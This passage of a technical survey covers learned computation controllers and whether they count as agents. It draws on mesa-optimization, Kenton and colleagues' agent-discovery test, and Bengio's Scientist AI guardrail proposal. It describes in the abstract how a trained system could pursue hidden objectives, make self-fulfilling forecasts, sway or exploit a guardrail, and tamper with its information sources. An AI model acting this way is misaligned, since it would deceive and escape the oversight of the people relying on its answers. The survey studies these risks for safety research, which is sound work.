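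The pretrained agent without letters eventually succeeded by using physical moves to trigger its own habits. Moving down two or three times in a row made it likely to continue to the lower right corner. The Sokoban agents that paced in circles similarly used moves to gain time for planning, so an agent that has no direct way to think may find one through its actions.

Two of the theory's assumptions matter for practical systems. The first is that the environment does not change while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a board game but not for driving. The second is that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent that expects a loss could put it off by thinking forever.

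### Training another learner offline

Spens, Burgess and Behrens (2025), in *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller that never works on the current problem at all. They wanted to model how a resting brain might choose which memories to replay. Their system alternates between two phases:

1. In the "sleep" phase, the controller takes a series of actions that train a second network, the learner, without contact with the world.
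2. In the "wake" phase, the learner attempts a task, and its score is the controller's main reward. The system also stores new experiences for the next sleep phase.

In the first test, the learner classified pictures of ten kinds of clothing. Each sleep phase allowed three actions, and the controller could train the learner on stored pictures, update a generator on those pictures, or train the learner on pictures from the generator. In one setting, the stored pictures covered all ten kinds. In the other, each round brought only two kinds, so the learner tended to forget the earlier ones.

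| Method | Accuracy, all kinds each round | Accuracy, two kinds each round |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 41.1% | 30.7% |
| Stored pictures only | 41.1% | 17.1% |
| Generated pictures only | 35.5% | 30.7% |

The controller found the better method in each setting, using real pictures in the first and generated ones in the second. It did no better than that method used alone, so these scores are not evidence that it adapted within a setting.

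The second test used a six-by-six maze in which one barrier appeared and another disappeared between rounds. After 50 recorded attempts at the new maze, the controller learned to update a world model and then train the learner on simulated attempts. The learner reached the goal 82% of the time, compared with 16% when it trained only on the recordings. The simulations alone could account for nearly all of that gap. Spens and colleagues did not report results for a fixed schedule of updating and then simulating, a comparison that would show what the learned control added.

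A separate network estimated which items were most worth training on, and using it raised the maze score to 87%. On the clothing pictures, the network favoured typical examples early in the sleep phase and unusual ones later.

The third test required a longer sequence of choices. The system saw 20 facts about a family tree or a map, and the controller had up to ten actions to infer as many others as it could. Every action except doing nothing carried a penalty of 0.2, and the phase had a 5% chance of ending after each step. On the map, the controller learned to save the observed facts first, which secured some reward if the phase ended early. It then built a graph from them, trained a model of how such facts relate to each other, and used that model to add new facts. Towards the end it became more likely to do nothing.

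### Effects that outlast the reward

These controllers differ in how long their choices go on having an effect, and in whether their reward covers all of it.

| Controller | What a choice changes | How long the direct effect lasts | What the reward covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute DQN | The action, and when the agent next looks | Up to 40 frames | The rest of the game, discounted |
| When-to-plan, fast network fixed | The next move, or up to 15 moves | Until the plan ends | Time to the goal in this episode |
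| When-to-plan, fast network learning | Also the fast network's training data | Into later episodes | Time to the goal in this episode |
| Thinking agent on the grid | Its own next moves | Until another thought or a run of moves redirects it | Success in this episode |
| Offline controller | The learner's weights | Until later training overwrites them | The next test, minus any charges |

The 2017 metacontroller could affect only one action. The when-to-plan controller has a much wider effect while the fast network is still learning, because each plan it calls for becomes an example for that network to imitate. These examples influence how the agent behaves in later episodes, when it may no longer be planning. The controller's reward stops at the end of the current episode, so training never credits it for how much its plans improve the fast network.

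The omission did no harm in this experiment because, as Labiosa and Hanna point out, planning in unfamiliar places was both the quickest way to the goal and the best source of examples. The offline controller's reward has a similar limit. With two kinds of clothing per round, the learner kept its weights for five rounds, but the controller received a separate reward after each round. A choice that helped on the next test but made later rounds harder would still have been rewarded.

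Neither group tested a case in which the short-term and long-term effects conflict. Such a conflict would arise if the penalty for planning outweighed its benefit in the present episode, but planning would have taught the fast network something useful for many later ones. Labiosa and Hanna kept the fast network fixed and found that high planning penalties made the controller react even where that network performed badly. If the network had still been learning, it would have received few examples from those places.

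## Is a trained controller a learned agent? Arguments since 2019

Thinker's policy makes the real moves in its game, so few people would object to calling it an agent. Controllers that only choose computations for a larger system are harder to classify. Since 2019 researchers have proposed several definitions of a learned agent, and the same network can be an agent under one definition but not another. These definitions are about trained systems in general, so applying them to computation controllers takes some interpretation.

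Two of the earlier controllers are good test cases because each has its own training signal. The 2017 computation controller chooses between consulting an expert and acting, and MCTSnet's simulation policy chooses the moves in each simulation.

### Search guided by an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that meets this definition. The training algorithm is also an optimizer, but programmers choose its objective. Nobody chooses the learned optimizer's objective, and training produces one that happens to work well in the training environment.

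The definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a shape that would do so. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues argue that training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers don't in general optimise anything themselves.

Once training ends, a learned optimizer acts on its own objective, which may match the training objective only in situations like those it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would still navigate well, but it would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

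The 2017 computation controller doesn't obviously meet either half of the definition. It takes the scene, the goal and the history as input and gives each option a probability in a single pass. It has no built-in procedure for trying out sequences of consultations before it picks one. Scoring every option can't count as search by itself, because an image classifier also scores every label.

The whole 2017 agent is a better candidate, since it tests actions on a simulator and revises them. But its designers built that loop, so training didn't discover it. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction when they call TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in tree search, an optimizer by design.

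MCTSnet's search is also deliberate, although its objective is harder to find than in ordinary tree search, which keeps an explicit score for each move. MCTSnet's learned vectors may contain an estimate of how good each move is, or only features that predict which move the slow search would make.

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs an optimization process, and they warn against reading it as a small agent hidden inside the network. Engineers put a computation controller in a network on purpose, so whether the controller is an optimizer is a separate question from whether the system around it has become one.

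### When training favours search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, ask when training would produce a learned optimizer at all. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training can spend everything on ready-made rules, which it has to divide among the $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search that supplies $x$ bits in whichever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

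$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

In an illustrative case, $P = 1000$ and a search supplies 10 bits per situation but takes 500 to build. With 10 situations, rules alone give each one 100 bits, while the search and the remaining rules together give 60. With 100 situations, rules alone give 10 bits and the combination gives 15. The search becomes worthwhile above 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it explains why they expect learned search mainly in varied, branching environments such as chess.

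Some of their other conditions suggest that computation controllers are less likely to learn search. They expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned search, because training can avoid the penalty by working out good rules in advance. The computation cost $\tau$ is such a penalty. They also expect a built-in search to reduce the need for a learned one, and both the 2017 agent and MCTSnet have built-in procedures for testing moves.

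However, $\tau$ usually applies only to steps that somebody counts. The 2017 controller is penalised for each consultation but not for the computation inside its own network. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a recurrent memory also favours learned search, because it gives a network more time to finish a calculation. The Sokoban networks that showed evidence of internal plans had a memory and no built-in search, and they were trained on varied levels with no separate penalty for passes within a move. This fits the theory, but the experiments did not vary these conditions one at a time, so they can't show which ones mattered.

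### Steering without search

A system might also push events towards some outcome without searching for ways to do it. In 2020 Abram Demski proposed separating the two abilities, and he restates the distinction in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner. A mesa-controller is anything that steers effectively towards an objective, including a searcher, a thermostat-like rule or a store of memorised interventions. ("Controller" here has its everyday engineering meaning, and has nothing to do with choosing computations.)

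Demski argues that a searcher and a non-searcher are equally concerning if they are equally effective. He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between them, because brute-force search shades into search with good heuristics, then into efficient methods such as binary search, then into direct calculation, decision trees and lookup tables. A commenter in the online discussion *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* makes the related point that a system built only from control-like elements might approximate search quite well, just as simple linear estimates can approximate the results of calculus.

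Richard Ngo objected that Demski's definition covers any highly competent policy. Demski responded by limiting mesa-control to policies that are not totally myopic. He argued that a competent question-answering policy that is totally myopic does not systematically steer the world in any direction, even if it is misaligned. But he was not sure how to define "totally myopic".

Computation controllers are difficult to classify as myopic or non-myopic. The 2017 controller can accept a penalty now for a better action later in the same scene, but it is completely myopic between scenes because the result of one scene never affects the reward for choices in another. In MCTSnet, the researchers could adjust the degree of myopia through $\gamma$, the weight on later improvements, although the horizon always ends at one predicted move.

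If a mesa-controller only has to look ahead within a single problem, the 2017 controller qualifies, and so does MCTSnet's policy when $\gamma$ is above zero. They steer mostly the system's memory, moving it towards states that lead to a better answer. If a mesa-controller has to steer events from one problem to the next, neither qualifies.

Demski also gives a good argument for a narrower definition based on whether the system represents an objective. A system without one may learn a harmful habit, but there is little reason to expect its other habits to push in the same direction, as they would if they served a represented objective. For example, a computation controller with a bad habit might consult an expert too often when planets are close together. A controller that represented low charges as its goal could find ways to avoid charges in situations that training never covered. Demski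 thinks this definition may prove more useful in practice, but he doesn't think the argument is enough to stop worrying about misaligned systems that lack a represented objective.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

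Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change, perhaps from repeated trials, will go left.

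To apply the test, an experimenter changes one of the rules that link actions to results and gives the system time to learn about the change. If the policy changes, the experimenter repeats the test with all the effects of the system's actions cut off. In the mouse example, nothing the mouse does now affects whether it gets the cheese, so it has no reason to adapt to the new rule. If the policy no longer changes, the system had been adapting because of the consequences of its actions.

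A similar step identifies the goal. The mouse adjusts when the ice becomes more or less slippery, but only if its position affects whether it gets the cheese. It responds to where the cheese is whether or not getting the cheese has any further effect. The mouse's goal is therefore the cheese, and its position is a means of getting it.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent. Its weights are fixed after training, so it stays the same when its actions begin to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They say the same of a thermostat. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change.

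The distinction can matter for safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommender systems from manipulating their users by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. If engineers fit that model to past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model and, through training, the recommendations. The whole process then adapts to how it influences people, even if the policy stays fixed between rounds of training.

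### Retrained and frozen controllers

In 2017, Hamrick and colleagues trained a separate computation controller at each of 21 values of the penalty $\tau$, and the controllers trained at higher $\tau$ used fewer steps. This shows the effect of training at different penalties. It resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require, but $\tau$ never changed for any single controller, so the result doesn't show that a trained controller adapts.

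The hard scene from the earlier illustration shows the difference. At $\tau = 0.05$, the best controller consults twice. Now suppose an engineer freezes its weights and raises $\tau$ to 0.15:

| Controller | Consultations | Total loss at τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after training at τ = 0.05 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Retrained at τ = 0.15 | 1 | 0.35 |

The frozen controller can't adapt to a new charge $\tau$, because none of its inputs contains $\tau$. This follows from its design, so no experiment is needed to show it.

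The same controller consulted more on harder scenes with its weights fixed. This is evidence that it had learned something about when computation helps, but it isn't adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because their test would require the controller's rule to change. The controller applied one rule to different inputs, as a thermostat does when the temperature falls.

A frozen controller could respond to a change if its inputs reflected that change. For example, engineers could train one network at many values of $\tau$ and give it the current value as an input. It would probably learn to consult less at high values, and would still do so after its weights were frozen. But a table listing the best number of consultations for each value of $\tau$ could do the same. To rule out a table, researchers would need to change something that training had never varied.

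The when-to-plan controller of Labiosa and Hanna shows that a controller's ability to adapt depends on the signals it receives. It receives a measure of the fast network's uncertainty, so a fixed rule can use the planner less as that network improves. But if the planner began to make mistakes, the uncertainty score might not change, and the rule would keep using the planner's bad plans.

A trained system with memory can also adapt through changes in its activity while its weights stay fixed. Demski uses the term "mesa-learning" for a trained system that has acquired its own learning procedure, which may or may not involve search. The 2017 computation controller has little opportunity to adapt to a faulty expert in this way, because its episode ends with the first real action, before it can compare the expert's prediction with the outcome. The Imagination-based Planner receives the result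 of each thruster burst before choosing the next. It could in principle detect that its world model had become unreliable and stop using it, but the experiments did not test this.

### How many agents?

The adaptation test can find more than one agent in a system. Kenton and colleagues apply it to actor-critic training, in which an actor picks an action and a critic estimates the reward each action would bring. They model the actor as trying to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic as trying to match the real reward. With these objectives, their method finds two agents. If a researcher models only the critic as an agent, a standard analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A less detailed model that treats the actor and critic as one agent gives the right answer.

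In the 2017 metacontroller, the action proposer, its critic and the computation controller have different training objectives. A model that includes these objectives and the training process would probably contain several agents. If the model leaves out the critic and gives the proposer the real loss as its objective, the proposer and the computation controller share part of their objective. Kenton and colleagues' method would then merge them because, as they acknowledge, it can't yet distinguish agents that share an objective.

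They also accept that the result depends on which variables a researcher includes. When the training process is included, the criterion is very broad. A critic only makes predictions, yet it counts as an agent because training would change its predictions if rewards arose differently. By the same reasoning, a network gate or an image classifier would count as an agent when considered together with its training process. The criterion helps show what a trained part responds to, but on its own it doesn't distinguish computation controllers from other trained networks.

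### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure to what degree a system pursues a goal, instead of only deciding whether it does. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), recent work does this for causal models and Markov decision processes, always relative to a candidate objective or a class of objectives.

Suppose a controller consults twice on the hard scene from the earlier illustration and acts at once on the easy one. This behaviour minimises the total loss at any $\tau$ between 0.02 and 0.08, but it also satisfies the objective "consult twice on scenes like this one and never on scenes like that one". Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick perfectly satisfies an objective that rewards it for whatever it does anyway. A measure of how well behaviour fits an objective is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the candidate objectives in advance,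 and even a good fit wouldn't show that the controller represents the objective.

*The Veto Variable* presents the dependence on a candidate objective as an advantage because it makes the researcher's interpretation explicit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and finds problems with approaches based on behaviour and on internal mechanisms. It proposes instead to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The disagreement is less serious for computation controllers, because their training objective is known and is a natural first candidate.

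Under an older measure by Orseau and colleagues, a system counts as an agent if knowing its objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because the description is already short. For example, the farsighted controller's whole policy in the two-bit problem is "open both bits", and mentioning a reward would only make the description longer.

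Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure agency by empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actions can carry into the observations it expects. They use it to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency in a simulated T-shaped maze. A computation controller's empowerment depends on what counts as an observation. If a controller can act or consult either of two experts, and each choice leads to a recognisably different input, its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, per choice. If only events in the outside world count, consulting one expert looks the same as consulting the other, and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

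*Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale for purpose whose lowest level is a system with no goal representation and purely reactive behaviour. The 2017 controller fits this level only partly. There is no evidence that it represents a goal, but it is not purely reactive, because its choices can depend on the results of earlier consultations.

Behaviour also becomes a less reliable guide as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong internal objective may still behave well, because behaving well is useful to it. This is a reason to examine a controller's internal activity as well as its choices, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

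### The two controllers compared

The argument for calling a computation controller an agent is that it has observations, choices and a reward, acts over several steps, and may trade computation against the quality of the result. The meta-level decision process describes it in the same terms that reinforcement learning uses for any other agent.

Most of these features, though, come from the problem rather than from anything the network learned. A controller with random weights has the same observations, choices and reward, and also acts over several steps. Only one feature, a sensible trade-off between computation and results, has to come from training. There is some evidence of this in the 2017 controller. MCTSnet's policy can't make that trade-off, because it isn't penalized for computation and cannot stop the search.

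The arguments against calling a trained controller a learned agent vary in strength. One is that the controller may be a reflex, a rule that turns each input directly into a choice. This is plausible for both controllers but hard to judge from behavior alone. The Sokoban network's gains from extra thinking time suggested that it planned, but researchers had to read and edit its memory to show that it used stored plans. Another argument is that training selected the controller using a reward that the controller itself does not represent. The 2017 controller does not observe $\tau$, but its weights could still contain something equivalent, such as an estimate of how much the next consultation will help and a threshold for how much help is enough.

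The remaining argument against calling the controller an agent is that most of its choices change only internal memory. This limits what the controller can do, and so how much harm it could cause. It is a weaker reason to deny agency, because people also plan in their heads before they act, and the adaptation test doesn't require a direct effect on the world. Changes to internal memory can also have large effects, as the consultations did in the five-planet task.

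| Claim | 2017 computation controller | MCTSnet simulation policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has observations, choices and a reward over several steps | True by construction | True by construction |
| It trades computation against results | Some evidence: more consultations on harder scenes | False by construction |
| It has learned which computations are useful | Weak evidence: with two experts it usually chose the better one but rarely gained from having both | Some evidence: it did somewhat better than a copied prior |
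| Retraining changes it when its choices have different consequences | Good evidence, from the 21 penalties | Likely, but not tested directly |
| It adapts to a new charge with its weights frozen | False by construction | Not applicable, because there is no charge |
| It adapts to other new consequences with its weights frozen | Untested | Untested |
| It searches internally for choices that satisfy an objective it represents | Untested | Untested |

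Researchers could test the last claim with the methods they used on Sokoban. They could train a probe to predict the expected benefit of another consultation from the 2017 controller's internal activity, then edit that activity and see whether the controller stops earlier or later. A positive result would show that the controller uses something like a value of computation. It would not show that the controller searches, because the controller could simply compare that value with a threshold, as a thermostat does with temperature.

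The Sokoban agents that walk in circles could be used to test whether a policy with frozen weights can adapt to what its own computation achieves. Circling helps these agents because it gives the network time to extend its planned routes. Researchers now know which channels store those routes, so they could restore these channels to their earlier values after every circle and leave the rest of the memory unchanged. Circling would then reduce the agent's reward without extending its plan. An agent that kept circling would be following a fixed habit triggered by an unfinished plan. If it stopped after a few circles and otherwise played normally, that would be evidence that the frozen policy had adapted.

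## A controller inside a system meant only to infer, 2025 and 2026

Most researchers who trained computation controllers did so for systems that act. A controller would be more troubling inside a system whose builders wanted no agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, the Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without goals of its own. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio announced a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. The work is still under way, so the dispute over whether the system would contain an agent rests for now on arguments rather than direct experiments.

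### A world model and an inference system

The Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories, which are cause-and-effect explanations of the data, and favours those that are short and fit well. The inference system takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and returns the probability that the answer is right. Let $D$ be the data, $T$ a theory and $\ell(T)$ its length in bits. In simplified notation,

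$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T).$$

The first quantity is the posterior, the probability of a theory given the data. If two equally short theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts a 20% chance of harm and the other predicts none, the system should report 10%. A system trained in the ordinary way could settle on either theory and report 20% or zero.

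Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most of the danger. They restrict two as a precaution. The Scientist AI can only output probabilities, and its training is meant to give it no preference about what happens in the world. By their definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained to assign high probability to the observed labels is not. The classifier would acquire a preference if engineers gave one class twice the weight of another.

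*The Scientist AI*, a later LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides the work between an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which produces hypotheses and arguments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), treats the same two parts mathematically and adds a scaffold, ordinary program code that decides which answers to release.

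### Which statements to examine

No computer can sum over every possible theory. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass in their 2025 paper. It's easy to say how likely rain is to wet the grass, but working out how likely it is that rain wet the grass means considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause. A trained network can estimate the answer in one pass. For harder questions, they suggest spending extra time on explanations, arguments and proofs.

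The 2026 design does this in four steps:

1. The generator reads the question and proposes a few statements that may bear on it.
2. The estimator judges how likely each statement is and samples whether it is true.
3. The estimator answers the question on the assumption that those sampled values are correct.
4. The system repeats this and averages the answers.

The generator does half of a computation controller's job, since it chooses where to look but has not learned when to stop. The designers fix one of its choices by requiring that, when the question involves someone's claim, the generator include the statement that the claim is true.

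*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. Suppose the estimator has to say how likely the patch is to cause a security breach, and gives these (invented) figures:

| Statement examined | Chance that it is true | Breach if true | Breach if false | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 2.0% |
| The patch is well documented | 80% | 1% | 3% | 1.4% |
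| The patch disables a login check | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.9% |

If the estimator were perfectly consistent, the three final estimates would be equal, because averaging over whether a statement is true cannot change the probability of something else. They differ only because the estimator is imperfect, which is also the only reason to examine statements. The generator can therefore influence the answer exactly where the estimator is unreliable. If a guardrail blocked patches with a risk above 5%, the choice of statement would determine whether this patch was blocked.

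Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator need not meet the estimator's safety standards, because a neutral estimator will evaluate whatever the generator produces. This protects well against bad arguments but less well against omissions. For example, the estimator may correctly evaluate the statement about documentation but never receive the one about the login check.

### Generative flow networks

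A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a generator trained in a way that is close to reinforcement learning. It is a policy that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. The 2025 paper traces the method to 2021 work led by Emmanuel Bengio, who had earlier trained network gates by policy gradient.

For theories, the reward $R(T)$ is the prior times the likelihood, $2^{-\ell(T)}P(D \mid T)$. The state is the unfinished theory and an action adds a piece to it. If each theory can be built in only one way, a common training loss is

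$$\Big(\log Z + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log R(T)\Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $Z$ is a learned number. If this loss is zero for every theory, the policy produces $T$ with probability $R(T)/Z$, which is the posterior. Nobody has to calculate $Z$, the sum of the rewards of all theories, because training finds it.

Suppose there are three theories with rewards of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. A policy that maximizes reward will build the first one every time. A GFlowNet will build them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The entropy bonus in the 2017 metacontroller has a similar effect, and would give exactly these proportions with $\log R$ as the reward and $\lambda = 1$. The bonus made that controller consult experts too often, but in inference the goal is to spread probability over the alternatives.

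However, Bengio and colleagues note that changing the "temperature" of the reward can turn a GFlowNet from a sampler into an approximate optimizer. For example, raising each of the three rewards to the tenth power makes the policy build the first theory about 90% of the time.

GFlowNets can also miss good theories they never try. Bengio and colleagues compare training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, and propose giving the system every theory human scientists have published as a starting point. They acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only for short theories in narrow domains.

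Bengio and colleagues suggest using the extra thinking time to run a GFlowNet that seeks short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the estimated probability. In the patch example, a reward for confident answers would favour the statement about documentation over the more relevant one, because it moves the estimate closer to zero. Bengio and colleagues instead want to reduce the error caused by limited computation, which they would measure with confidence intervals. But if a learned model also produces the intervals, the generator could learn to choose statements that narrow the interval without improving the estimate. MCTSnet avoided this problem because its reward compared each answer with a recorded move, but most questions about whether a claim is true have no recorded answer.

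### How agency could arise anyway

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on the answers. If training rewarded long-run accuracy, the system could score higher by making the world more predictable. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling. Two different election forecasts might each come true if published, so the system could determine the result by choosing which one to give.

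Their 2025 paper proposes several safeguards. Most of them were designed for the answers and theories, so they apply only partly to a controller that chooses computations:

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How far it covers a computation controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fixed data, with no feedback from the world | Answers that training favours for their effects | Fully, if the controller's reward also comes from the fixed data |
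| One correct probability for each question | A free choice among equally good answers | Partly, because many different computations can lead to equally good answers |
| Questions that assume the answer will have no effect | Self-fulfilling forecasts | Partly, because it limits what the answer is about but not which computations produce it |
| No memory between questions | Persistent goals and awareness of its situation | Between questions only |
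| A preference for short theories | Theories that contain hidden goals | Hardly, because the penalty is on theories and not on the controller's weights |

Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would lengthen a theory enough to divide its prior probability by 1,024, and Bengio and colleagues expect real agency to need many more than ten. The uniqueness safeguard is known not to cover questions that contradict the data. Such questions have no defined probability, so any answer would satisfy the training objective, and Bengio and colleagues would screen them out. They also warn that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the risks.

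### A limited agent, or none?

Suppose engineers train the generator by policy gradient, rewarding it for the accuracy of the final answer and subtracting a penalty $\tau$ for every statement it examines. One can reasonably argue that this makes the generator a small agent, because it has a range of actions and learns to pick statements as means to an end.

The exemption for classifiers doesn't clearly apply to a controller trained with a penalty on computation either. The data may determine which probability is right, but not how much computing time a slightly better estimate is worth. Someone has to choose $\tau$, and that choice is as arbitrary as giving one class double weight. So by the 2025 paper's criterion, such a controller has a preference.

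The other side can reply that this preference is very narrow. The controller chooses only computations, and its preference doesn't extend beyond the present answer. The definition of goal-directedness refers to preferences about an environment, and here the environment is just the system's own working memory.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggests measuring agency by how unlikely a system would be to reach its goals by chance. If one move in a hundred is good in a game of Go and a player needs about a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$, or about 664 bits. On the same measure, a controller that has to find the one useful statement among a hundred, five times in a row, scores about 33 bits, which is some agency but far less than a competent Go player has.

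The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues clarifies the disagreement. The controller would choose differently if engineers changed what each statement reveals and retrained it. But if they changed only what people do with the answers, retraining on the same fixed data would produce the same controller. It adapts to how its choices affect the answer, but not to how the answer affects the world. A system that adapts in the first way can fairly be called an agent, but Bengio and colleagues worry about the second.

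Critics of the 2025 proposal say it draws too sharp a line between agents and everything else. An engineer could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, just as other networks classify photographs. If someone then plays the moves it rates highest, the network becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. The critics also doubt that a system good at forming hypotheses about the world would fail to form any about itself.

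Defenders answer that agency comes in degrees and still depends on training. A system trained for years on a company's share price, with constant feedback from the world, would almost have to become good at influencing the world, while one trained on its outputs alone might do so only by accident. A controller trained on the accuracy of single answers is near the low end of this range, slightly above a plain predictor because its feedback covers several steps. Critics accept this ordering but point out that a less agentic design might need more computation to reach the same ability, and that the extra computation could bring back some agency, though nobody has measured either effect.

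In 2026 Bengio and colleagues responded to the worry that training might produce a hidden optimizer anyway. They argue that serious harm would need many coordinated false answers, that very few possible estimators give them, and that nothing in training favours those few. Their theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous estimator by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}},$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous estimators at any level of training loss before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is how much training can multiply that share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem itself is simple, and everything depends on whether the two factors are really small.

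Penalizing computation could make $C_{\text{bad}}$ larger. Stopping as soon as an action looks harmless always reduces the penalty, and it seldom reduces accuracy if harmful actions are rare in the training data. A guardrail that learned to stop this way would repeatedly underestimate unusual dangers. These errors would be coordinated even though no goal produced them, and an untrusted agent could learn to exploit them.

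*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes the related objection that a Scientist AI cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful system. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal already requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The critics reply that with such a capable guardrail, there may be little reason to use the untrusted AI. A controller that cuts computation short also makes a guardrail of any size less capable in practice.

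### What would widen the controller's scope

Keeping results between questions would save work. Suppose examining a statement improves the current answer by 0.03 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, but the stored result would improve each of the next ten answers by 0.02. A controller rewarded separately for each answer would skip the statement, whereas one rewarded for the whole session would gain 0.18 by examining it.

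That much is harmless, but a reward for the whole session also covers any effect one answer has on the next question. If vague answers lead people to ask easier questions, training will favour computations that produce vague answers. This is a small version of making the world more predictable. Memory makes such effects easier to exploit, but the session-long reward trains the controller to seek them. In the 2026 design, the estimator keeps no record of earlier questions, and its training may not use the consequences of its answers.

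A controller treats a web search or a laboratory test like any other computation, because each uses resources and returns information. But these tool calls also act on the world, and $\tau$ doesn't measure their side effects. Fornasiere and colleagues say that when two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to intervene to find out which is right. A controller rewarded for accuracy and allowed to run experiments would acquire that drive.

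Scientists will still want help choosing experiments, so the 2025 paper proposes a GFlowNet that suggests more informative experiments more often. People would carry them out, and a second copy of the system would check for danger. The paper also warns that the GFlowNet might favour plans that tamper with the source of the information, and proposes excluding such plans. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit would handle searching and tool use. This keeps the estimator's scope narrow, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent.

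The most direct way to widen the scope is to reward the controller for what happens after people receive its answers. Selection can have the same effect without an explicit reward. If engineers release several saved versions of a system and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, they may select a version that influences events. The 2026 paper forbids both practices. It allows later training data to include observed consequences as ordinary records, so one generation's answers can still affect what the next one learns, but neither generation is rewarded for that effect.

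| Question | Controller for a single answer | What would widen its scope |
|---|---|---|
| What does it observe? | The question and the statements examined so far | Earlier questions, or information about its own use |
| What can it choose? | The next statement, or to stop | Searches, programs and experiments |
| What is it rewarded for? | Accuracy on fixed data, minus a charge | Approval from users, or later events |
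| Over what horizon? | One answer | A session or a deployment |
| How do its choices reach the world? | Through one reported probability | Directly, through tools |

### How far the earlier experiments transfer

The closest precedents are controllers in systems that only gave answers: gates in image classifiers, MCTSnet, and language models penalized for length. All were trained on examples with known answers. They make it plausible that a generator could learn by policy gradient which statements help, at least on questions whose answers people can check.

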